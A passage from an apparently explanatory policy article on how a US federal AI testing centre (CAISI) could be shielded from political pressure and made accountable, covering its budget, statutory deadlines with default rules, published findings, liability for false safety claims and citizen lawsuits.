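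Kornbluh worries more about a government that does too little. She objects that CAISI is still part of the Commerce Department and that its budget is so small compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends each year overseeing drugs, which is 210 times as much. She and Cato could both be right. A test centre under political direction could ignore a danger at a friendly company and exaggerate one at a company the president dislikes.

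Making the centre an independent agency would help less than it once would have. Kornbluh explains that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to fire the heads of most such agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law. A fixed term therefore gives an American official little protection. A time limit on the order, like the one suggested earlier for emergency bans, would be more useful.

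A separate budget also gives only limited protection. Kornbluh points to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which gets its money from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't threaten its funding each year. But in 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had appointed, declined to request the next payment. A law could make the payments to an AI testing centre automatic and require the centre to spend them on testing.

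Kornbluh's best suggestion is to write specific duties and deadlines into the law, with a default rule that takes effect if officials miss them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards by certain dates and banned companies from burying the waste untreated if the agency was late. This gave both the agency and the industry a reason to finish on time. OpenAI's proposal for CAISI has the opposite default.

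Published reasons would help developers and also people harmed by a model. In *Cato’s Londoño*, a Cato Institute statement on the federal testing framework, Londoño asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model. A law could state that approval is no defence for a company that misled the testers. But without published findings, an injured person would struggle to learn what the company had told the testers.

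Judges can enforce these limits only if somebody can bring a case. Most export control decisions are exempt from ordinary court review. Congress could end that exemption, at least for orders against AI models, and let the affected company challenge an order within days. But companies won't sue an agency for being too lenient with them. For those cases, Kornbluh would let citizens sue to enforce the rules, as American environmental laws do, and let state attorneys general enforce federal requirements. Some of those lawsuits would be foolish or political, but judges can dismiss bad cases. Without such a right to sue, nobody outside Washington could make an inactive regulator do its job.
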